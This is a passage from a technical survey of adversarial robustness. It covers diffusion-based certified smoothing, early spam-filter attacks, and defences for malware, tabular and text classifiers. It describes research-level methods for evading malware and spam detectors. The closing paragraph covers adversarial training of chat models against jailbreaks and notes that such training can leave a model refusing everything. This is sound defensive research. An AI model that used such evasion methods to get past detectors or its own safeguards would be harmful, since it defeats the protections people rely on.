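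Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. Such a model expects an image of the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, while smoothing produces $x+\sigma\epsilon$. Multiplying the smoothed image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ makes the two match at the time $t$ for which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

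DiffPure removes noise in many steps, but here the model estimates the clean image in one step. This is faster, which matters when every image needs thousands of votes, and it was also more accurate. The single-step result is blurry but mostly faithful, while the usual process adds fresh noise at every step and produces new details that can turn the object into something else. Using many steps can still help if they add no noise. With a deterministic sampler that runs the model 35 times, one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images rose from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5.

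A diffusion model combined with a large pretrained classifier reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, without any new training. The next table breaks the result down by noise level.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

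The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. With the 10,000 copies used here, the ceiling is about 3.2σ, or 0.8 for the first row and 1.6 for the second. More noise raises it but destroys more of the picture.

Both of these methods combine perturbation removal with smoothness enforcement, since they clean the input to make the whole system smooth. *DiffSmooth* (2023) mixes the families further by purifying the image with a diffusion model and then applying local smoothing with a classifier already trained for smoothing.

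### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The following table compares the four approaches and adds a 2025 refinement of the last one. Each entry uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. Clean accuracy is for the version used at a radius of 0.5.

| Preparation for noise | Clean | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (2019) | 67% | 49% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
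| Smoothed adversarial training (2019) | 65% | 56% | 38% | 28% | 20% |
| Trained denoiser (2020) | 60% | 33% | 6% | – | – |
| Existing diffusion model (2022) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion model, retrained classifier (2025) | 79% | 74% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The existing diffusion model has a large advantage at small radii but does worse than smoothed adversarial training at a radius of 3. Carlini and colleagues suspect that it adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is heavy. Part of its advantage comes from the classifier's extra training data. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on a larger data set and 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Briefly training the second classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%, so the extra data are not essential.

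Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than deterministic methods do. At a radius of 1, the diffusion method of 2022 certifies 54.3% of images, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt network. Plain training with noise had already reached 37% in 2019.

The last row comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They start from the fact that the denoised image equals

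$$x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon),$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise. Any error in the estimate therefore produces an image unlike those the classifier learned from. Their method draws random noise, adjusts it by a gradient step so that the denoised image is harder to classify, and trains the classifier on the result. This is adversarial training again, with the attack on the defender's own noise.

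Their figures are higher than the 2022 method's at every radius tested, but they come from only 100 test images, so the margin of error is about nine points either way. At a radius of 0.5, the lead over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022, from 1,000 images, could easily be chance, but the improvement at 1.5 is too large for that. Training on randomly chosen noise already gives much of the benefit, with 68% at 0.5 and 49% at 1.5 in the same tests. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tried to improve the denoising instead. On 250 images, it gained two points over the 2022 method at a radius of zero and less at larger radii.

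Other recent work tries to reduce the computation required. DensePure, an earlier method that denoises in several steps and takes extra votes, needs up to 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the denoiser and the classifier with a single network. In pretraining, the network learns to give similar internal representations to versions of an image at neighbouring noise levels, and different ones to other images. It then learns to classify noisy images. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was on average 5.3 percentage points higher than that of the 2022 diffusion method, and up to 11.6 points higher at large radii, with about one 85th of the computation.

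*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It treats the network as linear around the input, calculates how the noise would spread through that linear model, and derives a distribution over the class probabilities. Standard smoothing is slow partly because it does not make this approximation. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast. But a deep network is not linear over noise of this size, so the strength of these certificates depends on how well the method accounts for the approximation error.

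## Why these defences were built for images

Researchers first studied attacks on classifiers in spam filtering. Nine years before the 2013 findings, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, in which every change to a message counts against the spammer. Yet adversarial training, perturbation removal and smoothness enforcement were all developed on photographs and handwritten digits. The reason is partly historical, but each defence also depends on properties of images.

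### The spam-filter attacks

Dalvi and colleagues attacked a naive Bayes spam filter, which is a linear classifier. Every word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam, and the filter blocks a message whose weights add up to more than a threshold. A spammer can disguise a message with the fewest changes by adding the words with the most negative weights. In a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

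Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the disguise. When a message looks innocent, this filter estimates the probability that a spammer produced it by altering an obvious piece of spam. It missed only 93 messages. But the test favoured the defence, because the researchers gave the filter the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the spammer planned against the old filter. When both sides kept adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that spammers added became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words soon looked innocent again.

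Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who doesn't know the filter but can send messages to a test account and see which get through. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker needed a median of 23 word changes to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past the other filter, after 261,000 and 119,000 queries. These figures leave out the 16% and 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a word that affected the answer. Trying only 1,000 common words raised the changes needed to 34 and 12, but took less than a tenth of the queries.

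### How images took over

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that many later researchers dated the field from 2014 and rediscovered older results. They also explain that the two 2013 findings had different motives: their own group wanted to evade malware detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what image networks had learned. Szegedy and colleagues expected that altering a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background, but almost invisible changes were enough. They got AlexNet, whose success on ImageNet in 2012 had drawn many researchers to deep learning, to classify photographs of quite different things as "ostrich" by changing each colour value by less than two steps on average.

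Timing also mattered. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, suggests that few researchers were interested in adversarial examples earlier because classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes. Around 2013, networks began to match people on several image benchmarks, and an absurd error on a nearly unchanged photograph became surprising, more so than a filter missing spam after someone adds 20 innocent words.

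Research then stayed on images because it relied on shared image data sets. Even Biggio and colleagues had illustrated their malware attack by turning a handwritten 3 into a 7, an example included in *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library for testing classifiers. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most later defences used at least one of the three. MNIST has since lost its importance, probably because defences did well on it early, and RobustBench doesn't rank models on it.

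Robust accuracy is also easier to measure on images. A tester needs the correct label for every attacked input, and paying people to label them all would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow and colleagues instead reused the original image's label, assuming that a small enough change to an image never changes its correct label. Any laboratory could then compute a score automatically and compare it with published ones. This doesn't work for spam, because a tester can't tell from the number of changed words whether a message still sells the product.

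*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) surveys only object recognition, because most publications dealt with it and its examples were easier to understand.

### Gradient steps that produce valid inputs

Adversarial training needs new attacked inputs at every update. PGD can generate them quickly because almost every point it reaches is a possible image. A colour value has 256 levels, so rounding PGD's result to the nearest level changes each value by at most half a level, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight levels. Rounding therefore hardly weakens the attack.

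Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Suppose a spam filter has one input per word, which is 1 if the word appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't. A gradient step might raise the input for "meeting" from 0 to 0.03 and do the same for hundreds of other words. Together these changes could shift the score a lot, as in the linear image classifier with 3,072 inputs. But each input in a real message must be 0 or 1, and rounding undoes every change. Biggio and colleagues point out that gradient methods pass through impossible inputs in such cases, so the attacker has to look for a valid input nearby.

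That search can be hard. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker with only query access can efficiently estimate the weights of a linear filter if its inputs are continuous, by changing one value at a time until the classification changes. With yes-or-no inputs, deciding whether a given word can ever affect the classification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This does little to protect the filter, because when all changes count equally, an efficient method still finds a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. In their experiments, it never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum.

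The difficulty is more serious for a defender, because adversarial training has to repeat the search for every example. A thorough search makes training slow, but a quick one produces weak examples. If the search ignores validity, the model learns to resist inputs that nobody can send and may stay vulnerable to those an attacker can send. Biggio and colleagues also note that an attacker can't always set a detector's inputs independently, because adding content to a PDF can change several of them at once.

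### Regularities that help to remove a perturbation

Perturbation removal relies on natural images being predictable. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, edges continue and textures repeat, so a program can estimate a missing pixel from the ones around it, as total variation minimisation does.

MagNet relies on a more general form of this idea, the manifold assumption, which Serban and colleagues describe as the basis of many ideas in machine learning. A generative model that relies on this assumption can also invent some detail, because details such as the exact grain of a wooden table rarely affect what the picture shows.

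Other data often lack this redundancy. Age and income may be neighbouring columns in a table, but their values need not be similar, so smoothing them makes no sense. One wrong byte can stop a program from running. A language model that restores an altered sentence to fluent English can drop the word "not" and reverse the meaning.

Cleaning also fails when the attacked input already looks natural. Biggio and colleagues had their attacker minimise

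$$g(x)-\lambda\,\hat p(x),$$

where $g$ is the detector's score, which is high for malicious files, $\hat p$ estimates how densely legitimate examples lie around $x$, and λ sets the weight of the second term. They added this term because following the score alone can lead into regions with no data, where an attacker who works on a substitute model can't rely on the result. It also makes the malicious file resemble legitimate ones, so a purifier trained on legitimate files would find little to correct. A spammer who adds ordinary words achieves much the same. Image purifiers have this weakness too, as the attack on Defense-GAN showed, but a small budget gives the attacker less room to exploit it.

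### Small changes that leave the class alone

Smoothness enforcement aims to make a classifier give the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, which is sensible only if the true class also stays the same. Szegedy and colleagues considered this a safe assumption for most computer vision problems. Goodfellow and colleagues supported it by arguing that digital images often store only 8 bits per colour value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to such a difference. For MNIST they allowed a much larger change of 0.25, because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink. The precision argument doesn't cover the conventional budget of 8/255 either, since that is well above 1/255.

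In MNIST, images of different digits can be close under a norm, while images of the same digit can be far apart. Goodfellow measured the distances between digits of different classes, and the size of random noise that leaves a 4 readable. The table gives three of those measurements, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last row is calculated for a pure white upright stroke, 20 pixels tall, that moves one pixel sideways on a black background. Twenty pixels turn black and twenty turn white, so the ℓ2 length of the change is √40.

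| Change | Pixels changed | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a 4 to a 9, closest pair in ℓ2 | 110 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| From a 4 to a 9, closest pair in ℓ∞ | 121 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| Random noise added to a 4 | 784 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Stroke moved by one pixel | 40 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

Qian and Wegman's MNIST tests used an ℓ2 budget of 3, which allows an attacker to turn the first 4 into a real 9. A classifier that still outputs "4" is then wrong, and a certificate at that radius would guarantee the error. The same budget excludes the one-pixel shift, although the shifted stroke looks the same to a person. A classifier could therefore pass the test and still fail on a digit written slightly further to the right.

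Goodfellow recommends ℓ∞ over ℓ2 for images because it stops the attacker from drawing or erasing a stroke by concentrating the whole change on a few pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 permits the noise and rules out both changes from 4 to 9, but it also excludes the shift, which has the largest possible ℓ∞ size. An ℓ∞ limit doesn't always preserve the true class either. Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that people could no longer classify correctly after changes of at most 8/255.

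Both problems are worse outside images. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a malware author can encrypt most of a program without changing what it does. The columns in a table of customers have no common unit, so anyone defining a norm would have to decide how many years of age count as much as a thousand dollars of income. Biggio and colleagues say that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost in the particular application, which is how the spam researchers had measured changes from the start.

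### Do real attackers make small changes?

Even with images, attackers may not keep the norm of their perturbations small. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. An attacker trying to evade a detector would rather change the input as much as the constraints allow and get a confident wrong answer than stop just across the decision boundary.

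In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make undetectable changes. They found no compelling case, although they counted well over fifty papers that assumed roughly this restriction. They sorted attackers by what each is free to send.

| Restriction on the attacker | Example |
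|---|---|
| The change must be undetectable | None found |
| The original content must survive | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright detector |
| The input must not look suspicious | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| The input must carry certain content | Spam and malware |
| No restriction | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

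People who watch a pirated match will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the pirate doesn't need to make subtle changes. Gilmer and colleagues also reject the popular example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, because an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The more recent attack on AI shopping agents is closer to a realistic threat, since a seller has a motive to alter a product photo, but even in that attack the changes were visible.

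Gilmer and colleagues tested how such freedom affects a defence by attacking the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues in ways that kept the digit readable but did not limit the norm of the change. Accuracy fell to 0% when they changed only background pixels at a short distance from the digit. Another attack, which required no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

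The simplest attack changes nothing at all. The attacker tries ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then uses that input again and again. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier, so its value depends on how often attackers use the kind of perturbation it resists. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse gives up 5.9 points of clean accuracy compared with the best ordinary network, and gains about 75 points under attack if the ordinary network's robust accuracy is zero. If all errors are equally costly, it makes fewer errors overall only when attackers perturb more than

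$$\frac{5.9}{5.9+75.3}\approx7\%$$

of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues report almost the same threshold, 7.1%, for a defence on ImageNet. Both calculations assume that attackers stay within the budget.

### Small norms as a minimum test

Goodfellow was one of Gilmer's co-authors and agrees that norm budgets don't describe real attacks. Goodfellow prefers to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a clean input or succeeds. A photograph of an apple in a mesh bag fits this definition because Goodfellow took the photograph to confuse a vision model, which labelled it "material".

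Goodfellow nevertheless defends small-norm tests as basic research, because the rules are clear, the scoring is automatic and the problem has proved extremely difficult. In the joint paper, Goodfellow also disagrees with his co-authors about ordinary test errors. An attacker cares how easy an error is to find and repeat, as well as how common errors are. FGSM finds an error near almost any image, even if such errors make up a negligible share of all possible inputs.

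Small-norm robustness is also a minimum requirement for many image systems. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, so a model that fails against tiny changes fails against that attacker too. This reasoning holds only if the attacker can make tiny changes, which is often impossible with a program or a message, and if those changes don't alter the true class.

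Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, especially for a model trained to pass. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple, general method would solve the small-norm problem and also work on inputs that are harder to score. Instead, the best results came from optimising the test criterion directly, and the resulting robustness did not extend beyond the chosen norm, as the background attack on the MNIST network shows. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest leaving some kinds of content-preserving change out of training and using them for testing. They don't expect this to stop a determined attacker, but it would reveal a defence that works only against the changes it was trained on.

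A 2019 post, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, likewise treats small perturbations as a research problem, and adds that errors can be exposed without an attacker. A company that tests thousands of inputs and keeps those that earn the most clicks may accidentally select inputs that the model gets wrong. This is a good reason to study worst-case errors outside security, although nothing limits such a selection process to small perturbations either.

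## What happens on malware, tables and text

An attacker who alters a program has to keep it working, which limits the possible changes but also makes most image defences hard to apply. Rashid and Such (2022) estimated in *StratDef* that only about 50 of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous seven years dealt with malware.

### Altering a program or its features

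Many malware detectors classify a program from a list of features that an extractor computes from it. In Drebin, a public collection of Android apps, these features are yes-or-no entries for things like permissions, suspicious system calls and network addresses. An attack in "feature space" edits this list directly, while an attack in "problem space" edits the program, and the extractor then computes a new list.

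Many of the feature lists that a feature-space attack can produce don't correspond to a working program. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Android, where an app must declare the permissions it uses. Deleting a declaration causes an error when the app runs, but declaring an unused permission does no harm. Rashid and Such point out that an attacker can't add 0.001 to a call to GetTempPath(). The attacker has to find a different call that does the same job.

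*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out four constraints that the designer of a problem-space attack should specify.

1. Available transformations: the edits that the attacker can make automatically.
2. Preserved semantics: the tests that check whether the program still does what it did before.
3. Plausibility: whether an analyst who inspects the file would take it for a genuine program.
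4. Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change survives tools that process the file before the detector does, such as one that strips out unused code.

These constraints replace a perturbation budget. No single number like 8/255 describes how far a program may change, so a threat model for malware has to list the permitted edits. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that effective defences often require the defender to know this list, which partly explains why they are hard to design.

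### Twelve attacks and four defences

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, compared twelve attacks and four defences on Android malware. They used Drebin, which they cut from about 550,000 features to 500, and APDS, a set of 398 apps with 330 features. Any change to a yes-or-no feature has an ℓ∞ size of 1, so they counted the changes instead.

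Without a defence, seven of the twelve attacks got every malicious APDS app past the detector. On Drebin, the best attack succeeded only 32.8% of the time. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that cutting the number of features left the attacks with fewer to change.

The next table shows the share of malicious APDS apps that evaded each version of the detector. Random nullification switches off a random set of features during training and use. MalGAN is a generative network that learns which features to add.

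| Attack | No defence | Distillation | Random nullification | Adversarial training | Vote of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 85.6% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| FGSM steps with rounding | 100% | 100% | 13.7% | 7.8% | 100% |
| Adding features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Removing features | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding and removing in turn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.5% | 100% |
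| MalGAN | 77.1% | 95.8% | 100% | 62.5% | 12.5% |

Of these methods, only adversarial training helped much, and it did best against rounded FGSM, the attack used in training. Distillation was no more useful than it had been on images. Random nullification missed 85.6% of unaltered malware, so its 13.7% in the second row is not evidence of a good defence.

The defence failed completely when the attacker removed features. Podschwadt and Takabi exclude removal from their threat model because it may break the program, which is reasonable for a permission the malware needs. But the results also show that the test was too weak. An attacker who may both add and remove features could just remove them and succeed every time, yet the attack that alternated between the two succeeded only 25.5% of the time. The test set is also small, with only about 50 malicious apps, so each one accounts for about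 two percentage points.

Rashid and Such object that the comparison did not sufficiently account for what a real program allows. In their own tests, only a few adversarially trained models protected substantially better than undefended ones. Their alternative, StratDef, switches between many different models so the attacker cannot tell which one will answer. They report that it raises accuracy by more than 50% in the worst conditions. However, their attackers did not know which models it contained, and an attacker who found out might do much better.

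### Adversarial training with permitted edits

The min-max objective needs only one change to work for malware:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\bar x\in S(x)}L(\theta,\bar x,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum covers $S(x)$, the set of versions of $x$ that still work, instead of all inputs within a distance ε. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied this objective to binary features.

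If the attacker may only add features, an app with 10 of the 330 APDS features has $2^{320}$ permitted versions, far too many to check, so the training procedure needs a shortcut. One method takes several FGSM steps as if the features were continuous and then rounds the result. Another sets a feature to 1 if its gradient is at least as large as the root mean square of all the gradients. On the undefended APDS detector, the first method always succeeded, while the second did no better than leaving the malware unaltered.

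Other detectors read the file itself. MalConv, a common test model, converts each byte into a short vector of numbers and passes the sequence through a convolutional network. Lucas and colleagues adapted adversarial training to such detectors in 2023. They trained on weak versions of three attacks, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024). The first attack replaces instructions with equivalent ones, the second moves code to a different part of the file, and the third appends bytes.

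Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, report that this reduced the attacks' success rate from 90% to 5% in controlled settings, but that training typically took 8 to 12 times as long. Gibert and colleagues caution that it guarantees nothing against attacks that differ much from those used in training.

Training on altered files that don't run takes less computation. *ATWM* (Li, Zhang and Guo, 2023) inserts or overwrites bytes at random places in each file, using either random values or the original bytes shifted along the gradient. The detector's clean accuracy stayed at about 91.4%. Its accuracy against GAMMA, an attack that adds content from harmless programs, rose only from 62.0% to 66.2% at the largest attack size. On another data set, where the detector had to distinguish nine malware families, it rose from 60.6% to 77.2%. Files that don't run can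 therefore be useful for training, but they may be a poor substitute for an attacker's edits.

### Dropping and coarsening features

A cleaned file goes only to the detector, so it does not have to run. This gives the defender more freedom than the attacker, but knowing what to remove is still hard. ATWM deletes 10-kilobyte stretches in which the bytes barely vary, since these are usually filler. The full ATWM system raised accuracy from 81.6% to 91.2% against an attack that inserts one repeated byte. An attacker who knows about the filter can insert varied bytes instead, and content copied from harmless programs, as in GAMMA, will usually pass through it.

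Coarsening malware features is the counterpart of reducing an image's colour depth. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018) reduces every feature to a yes-or-no value, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a harmless call the program already makes. It combines this with adversarial training and a vote among classifiers that each use a random subset of the features.

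Chaudhary and Doppalpudi compared all three families on EMBER, a data set that describes each Windows program with 2,381 numbers. Their method estimates how uncertain the detector is about each input. When the uncertainty is high, it rounds the features more coarsely and uses a second model.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Reported running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 72.3% | 1× |
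| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 28.6% | 10× |
| Voting over chunks | 89.3% | 43.3% | 4× |
| Coarser features | 90.9% | 58.2% | 1.3× |
| Coarsening by uncertainty | 91.0% | 34.4% | 1.76× |

Fixed coarsening takes little compute but stops few attacks. The runtime overhead listed for adversarial training looks like a mistake, because the method slows training but the finished network runs as fast as any other with the same architecture. Without that overhead, adversarial training would be the best choice in the table for anyone who has enough compute for the training.

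The figure for the last method is also doubtful. An attack adapted to the defence succeeded 31.5% of the time, less often than ordinary PGD at 35.2%, which suggests that the adapted attack was weak. Li and colleagues found in their survey that cleaning helps against attackers who know little about the system or only part of it, but not against white-box attackers, the same weakness that image defences had.

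### Voting over chunks of a file

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to every input value, which makes no sense for bytes. Two earlier defences instead made many copies of the file, classified each copy and took a vote. One blanked out random bytes in each copy, and the other deleted them. The deletion method has a certified accuracy of 91% against edits of up to 128 bytes, but real attacks often insert thousands. Random deletion also leaves most of an inserted block in every copy. About 97% remained in the tests by Gibert and colleagues, where the method deleted 3% of the bytes.

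Their own method limits the number of votes that one block can influence.

1. Pad each section of the file to a multiple of the chunk size, for example 512 bytes.
2. Split the file into chunks that do not overlap.
3. Classify each chunk separately, using a network trained on single chunks.
4. Return the majority answer, counting a tie as malicious.

The method involves no random sampling, so its guarantee is certain. With chunk size $z$, a block of $p$ bytes can touch at most $\Delta=\lceil p/z\rceil+1$ chunks. If the attacker overwrites existing bytes, each affected chunk can switch sides, which reduces the malicious lead by two votes. If the attacker inserts new bytes, each new chunk reduces the lead by one. Writing $n_m$ and $n_b$ for the malicious and harmless votes, the answer stays "malicious" if

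$$n_m\ge n_b+2\Delta\ \text{ (overwriting)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad n_m\ge n_b+\Delta\ \text{ (inserting)}.$$

Suppose 90 of a file's 100 chunks vote malicious and 10 vote harmless, a lead of 80 votes. The file will still be classified as malicious if an attacker overwrites a block 39 chunks long or inserts one 79 chunks long. The rule for insertion can be one vote short, because a block that starts in the unused end of an existing chunk can flip that chunk's vote as well as add new chunks. This hardly matters for a file with hundreds of chunks.

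The table gives certified accuracy for MalConv with 512-byte chunks, on files of up to one megabyte.

| Size of the block relative to the file | Overwriting | Inserting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 30% | 80.46% | 91.57% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 80% | – | 65.08% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

Voting lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 96.96% to 96.06%. Gibert and colleagues also attacked 500 malicious files with a combination of insertion methods. The undefended MalConv detected 33.0% of the altered files, random blanking 25.0%, random deletion 66.0% and chunk voting 85.2%. The certificate alone covered 81.6%. The attack used a short search without gradients, so a better attack might lower the four detection rates, but not the certified 81.6%.

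The zeros in the table follow from the voting rule. An attacker who adds as much harmless content as the original file contains can outvote the original content, even if every part of it is classified as malicious. Gibert and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply at that point. A program still works when it doubles in size, so an attacker can exceed the budget. The defence still makes evasion more conspicuous, since attacks on the other detectors sometimes need only a few hundred bytes.

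Fleshman and colleagues tried to remove the benefit of insertion by forbidding negative weights in the network, so that added content can never lower the malicious score. This reduces clean accuracy somewhat, because the network can no longer use evidence that a file is harmless. The defence also needs the network to have a single output score, because added content could raise a separate "harmless" score.

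### A certificate for feature lists

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply voting to features instead of bytes. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50 and make 50 altered copies of each program's feature list. In each copy, they set a fifth of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. Clean accuracy was 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for the undefended detector.

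The robustness test was mild. An engine rewrote the malware's instructions without changing what the programs do, and the undefended detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten programs. Only when Giri and colleagues also disturbed 40% of the feature groups at random did its detection rate fall to 84.14%, while the smoothed detector's stayed at 99.60%. The smoothed detector had trained on similar disturbances, and random changes are much easier to resist than changes an attacker picks to fool the detector.

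A more serious problem is that the certificate uses the formula $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which assumes Gaussian noise on every input, although here most features receive none. For example, a detector might look at one feature and answer "malicious" if it exceeds 0.5. If a program has a value of 0.501, the feature is unchanged in about 72% of the copies, noisy in 8% and zero in 20%, so the detector labels about 76% of them "malicious". With σ = 0.3 and enough copies, the formula gives a radius of about 0.21. But lowering the feature by just 0.002 flips the label of every unchanged copy, which changes the majority vote. The reported radii are therefore not guarantees, though the voting may help in practice.

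### Tables and budgets that differ by column

Many columns in a table contain numbers that can change in small steps, so PGD can run on them, but it is hard to set a budget that matches the changes an attacker can make. Suppose a bank rescales every column of its loan applications to run from 0 to 1 and trains with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. If ages span 60 years and incomes span $200,000, the budget allows changes of three years and $10,000. The number of dependents runs from 0 to 5, so the budget allows a change of a quarter of a person, which rounds to zero. Yet the bank can check an applicant's age against an identity card, while an extra dependent may be easy to invent. The model therefore learns to resist false ages, which the bank would catch anyway, but remains vulnerable to invented dependents.

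Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit with

$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon ,$$

where the matrix Ω weights the columns. If Ω is diagonal, column $i$ alone can change by up to $\varepsilon/\Omega_{ii}$. A defender who knows that some columns are out of the attacker's reach can also exclude them from the perturbation.

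Ω can also account for columns that vary together, such as age and number of dependents. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the limit becomes

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\le\varepsilon .$$

If two columns each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, raising both by 1 uses 1.03 of the budget. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 uses 4.47, although both changes have the same ℓ2 length. The training examples therefore look more like real rows.

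Two other versions allow larger changes to columns that influence the prediction more. This makes sense if attackers concentrate on those columns, but an important column can be impossible to alter.

In tests on working Windows malware, the attacks only added bytes to files and affected just three groups of EMBER features. Every non-uniform budget gave better detection than a uniform one with the same average perturbation length. Training that perturbed only those three groups represented ideal knowledge of the attack. The budget based on the covariance of harmless files came closest to it at all but one budget size, without using knowledge of the attack.

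One attack on PDF malware detectors adds, removes and swaps objects in the files. The detector caught 11.1% of the altered files after ordinary training, 87.4% after uniform adversarial training and 92.9% with the covariance budget, so most of the improvement came from adversarial training itself. Clean accuracy was 99.52%, 97.64% and 97.83%, respectively. These results show that training on feature lists can protect against attacks on real files.

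The choice of budget mattered more for spam accounts on Twitter, which Erdemir and colleagues described with 31 features. With an average training perturbation of length 1, the detector trained with a uniform budget caught 53.2% of accounts altered by DeepFool, while the one trained with the covariance budget caught 88.8%. The covariance budget also raised clean accuracy by about a percentage point. Non-uniform budgets also did better on 155 altered credit applications, but the experiment treated whole-number columns as continuous, so some of the altered applications may be impossible.

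Erdemir and colleagues extended two certification methods to non-uniform budgets. One was randomized smoothing, with noise shaped like the data. With the other, they could certify 34.7% of spam accounts under a uniform budget and 80.2% under a covariance budget, using the same network. The network is no safer under the covariance budget, because the certificate just covers a differently shaped set of changes. It is more useful only if real attackers stay within that set.

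### Adversarial training on word vectors

A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector of numbers. A training program can move that vector by any amount, even though nobody can send the model a word that lies 3% of the way from "good" to "bad".

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied adversarial training to text classifiers in 2016. Their method rescales the word vectors, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to them, moves them a fixed distance in that direction and trains on the result. Without the rescaling, the network could make the vectors so long that the perturbation hardly mattered. As in FGSM training, the perturbation step roughly doubles the computation. On film reviews, the error rate fell from just over 7% to about 6%. They presented the method as a way to improve ordinary accuracy, not as a defence, because the moved vectors don't match any real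 word, so an attacker cannot send them.

The idea has since returned as a defence for chat models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. Searching for new adversarial text at every training step is very slow, and Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the computation made adversarial training impractical for large language models. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search by perturbing the token vectors, and Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the values in the model's hidden layers. Both groups reported better resistance to attacks made of real text, with far less computation than training on such text would take. A model could satisfy this kind of training by refusing everything, so it also has to be trained on ordinary requests it should answer.

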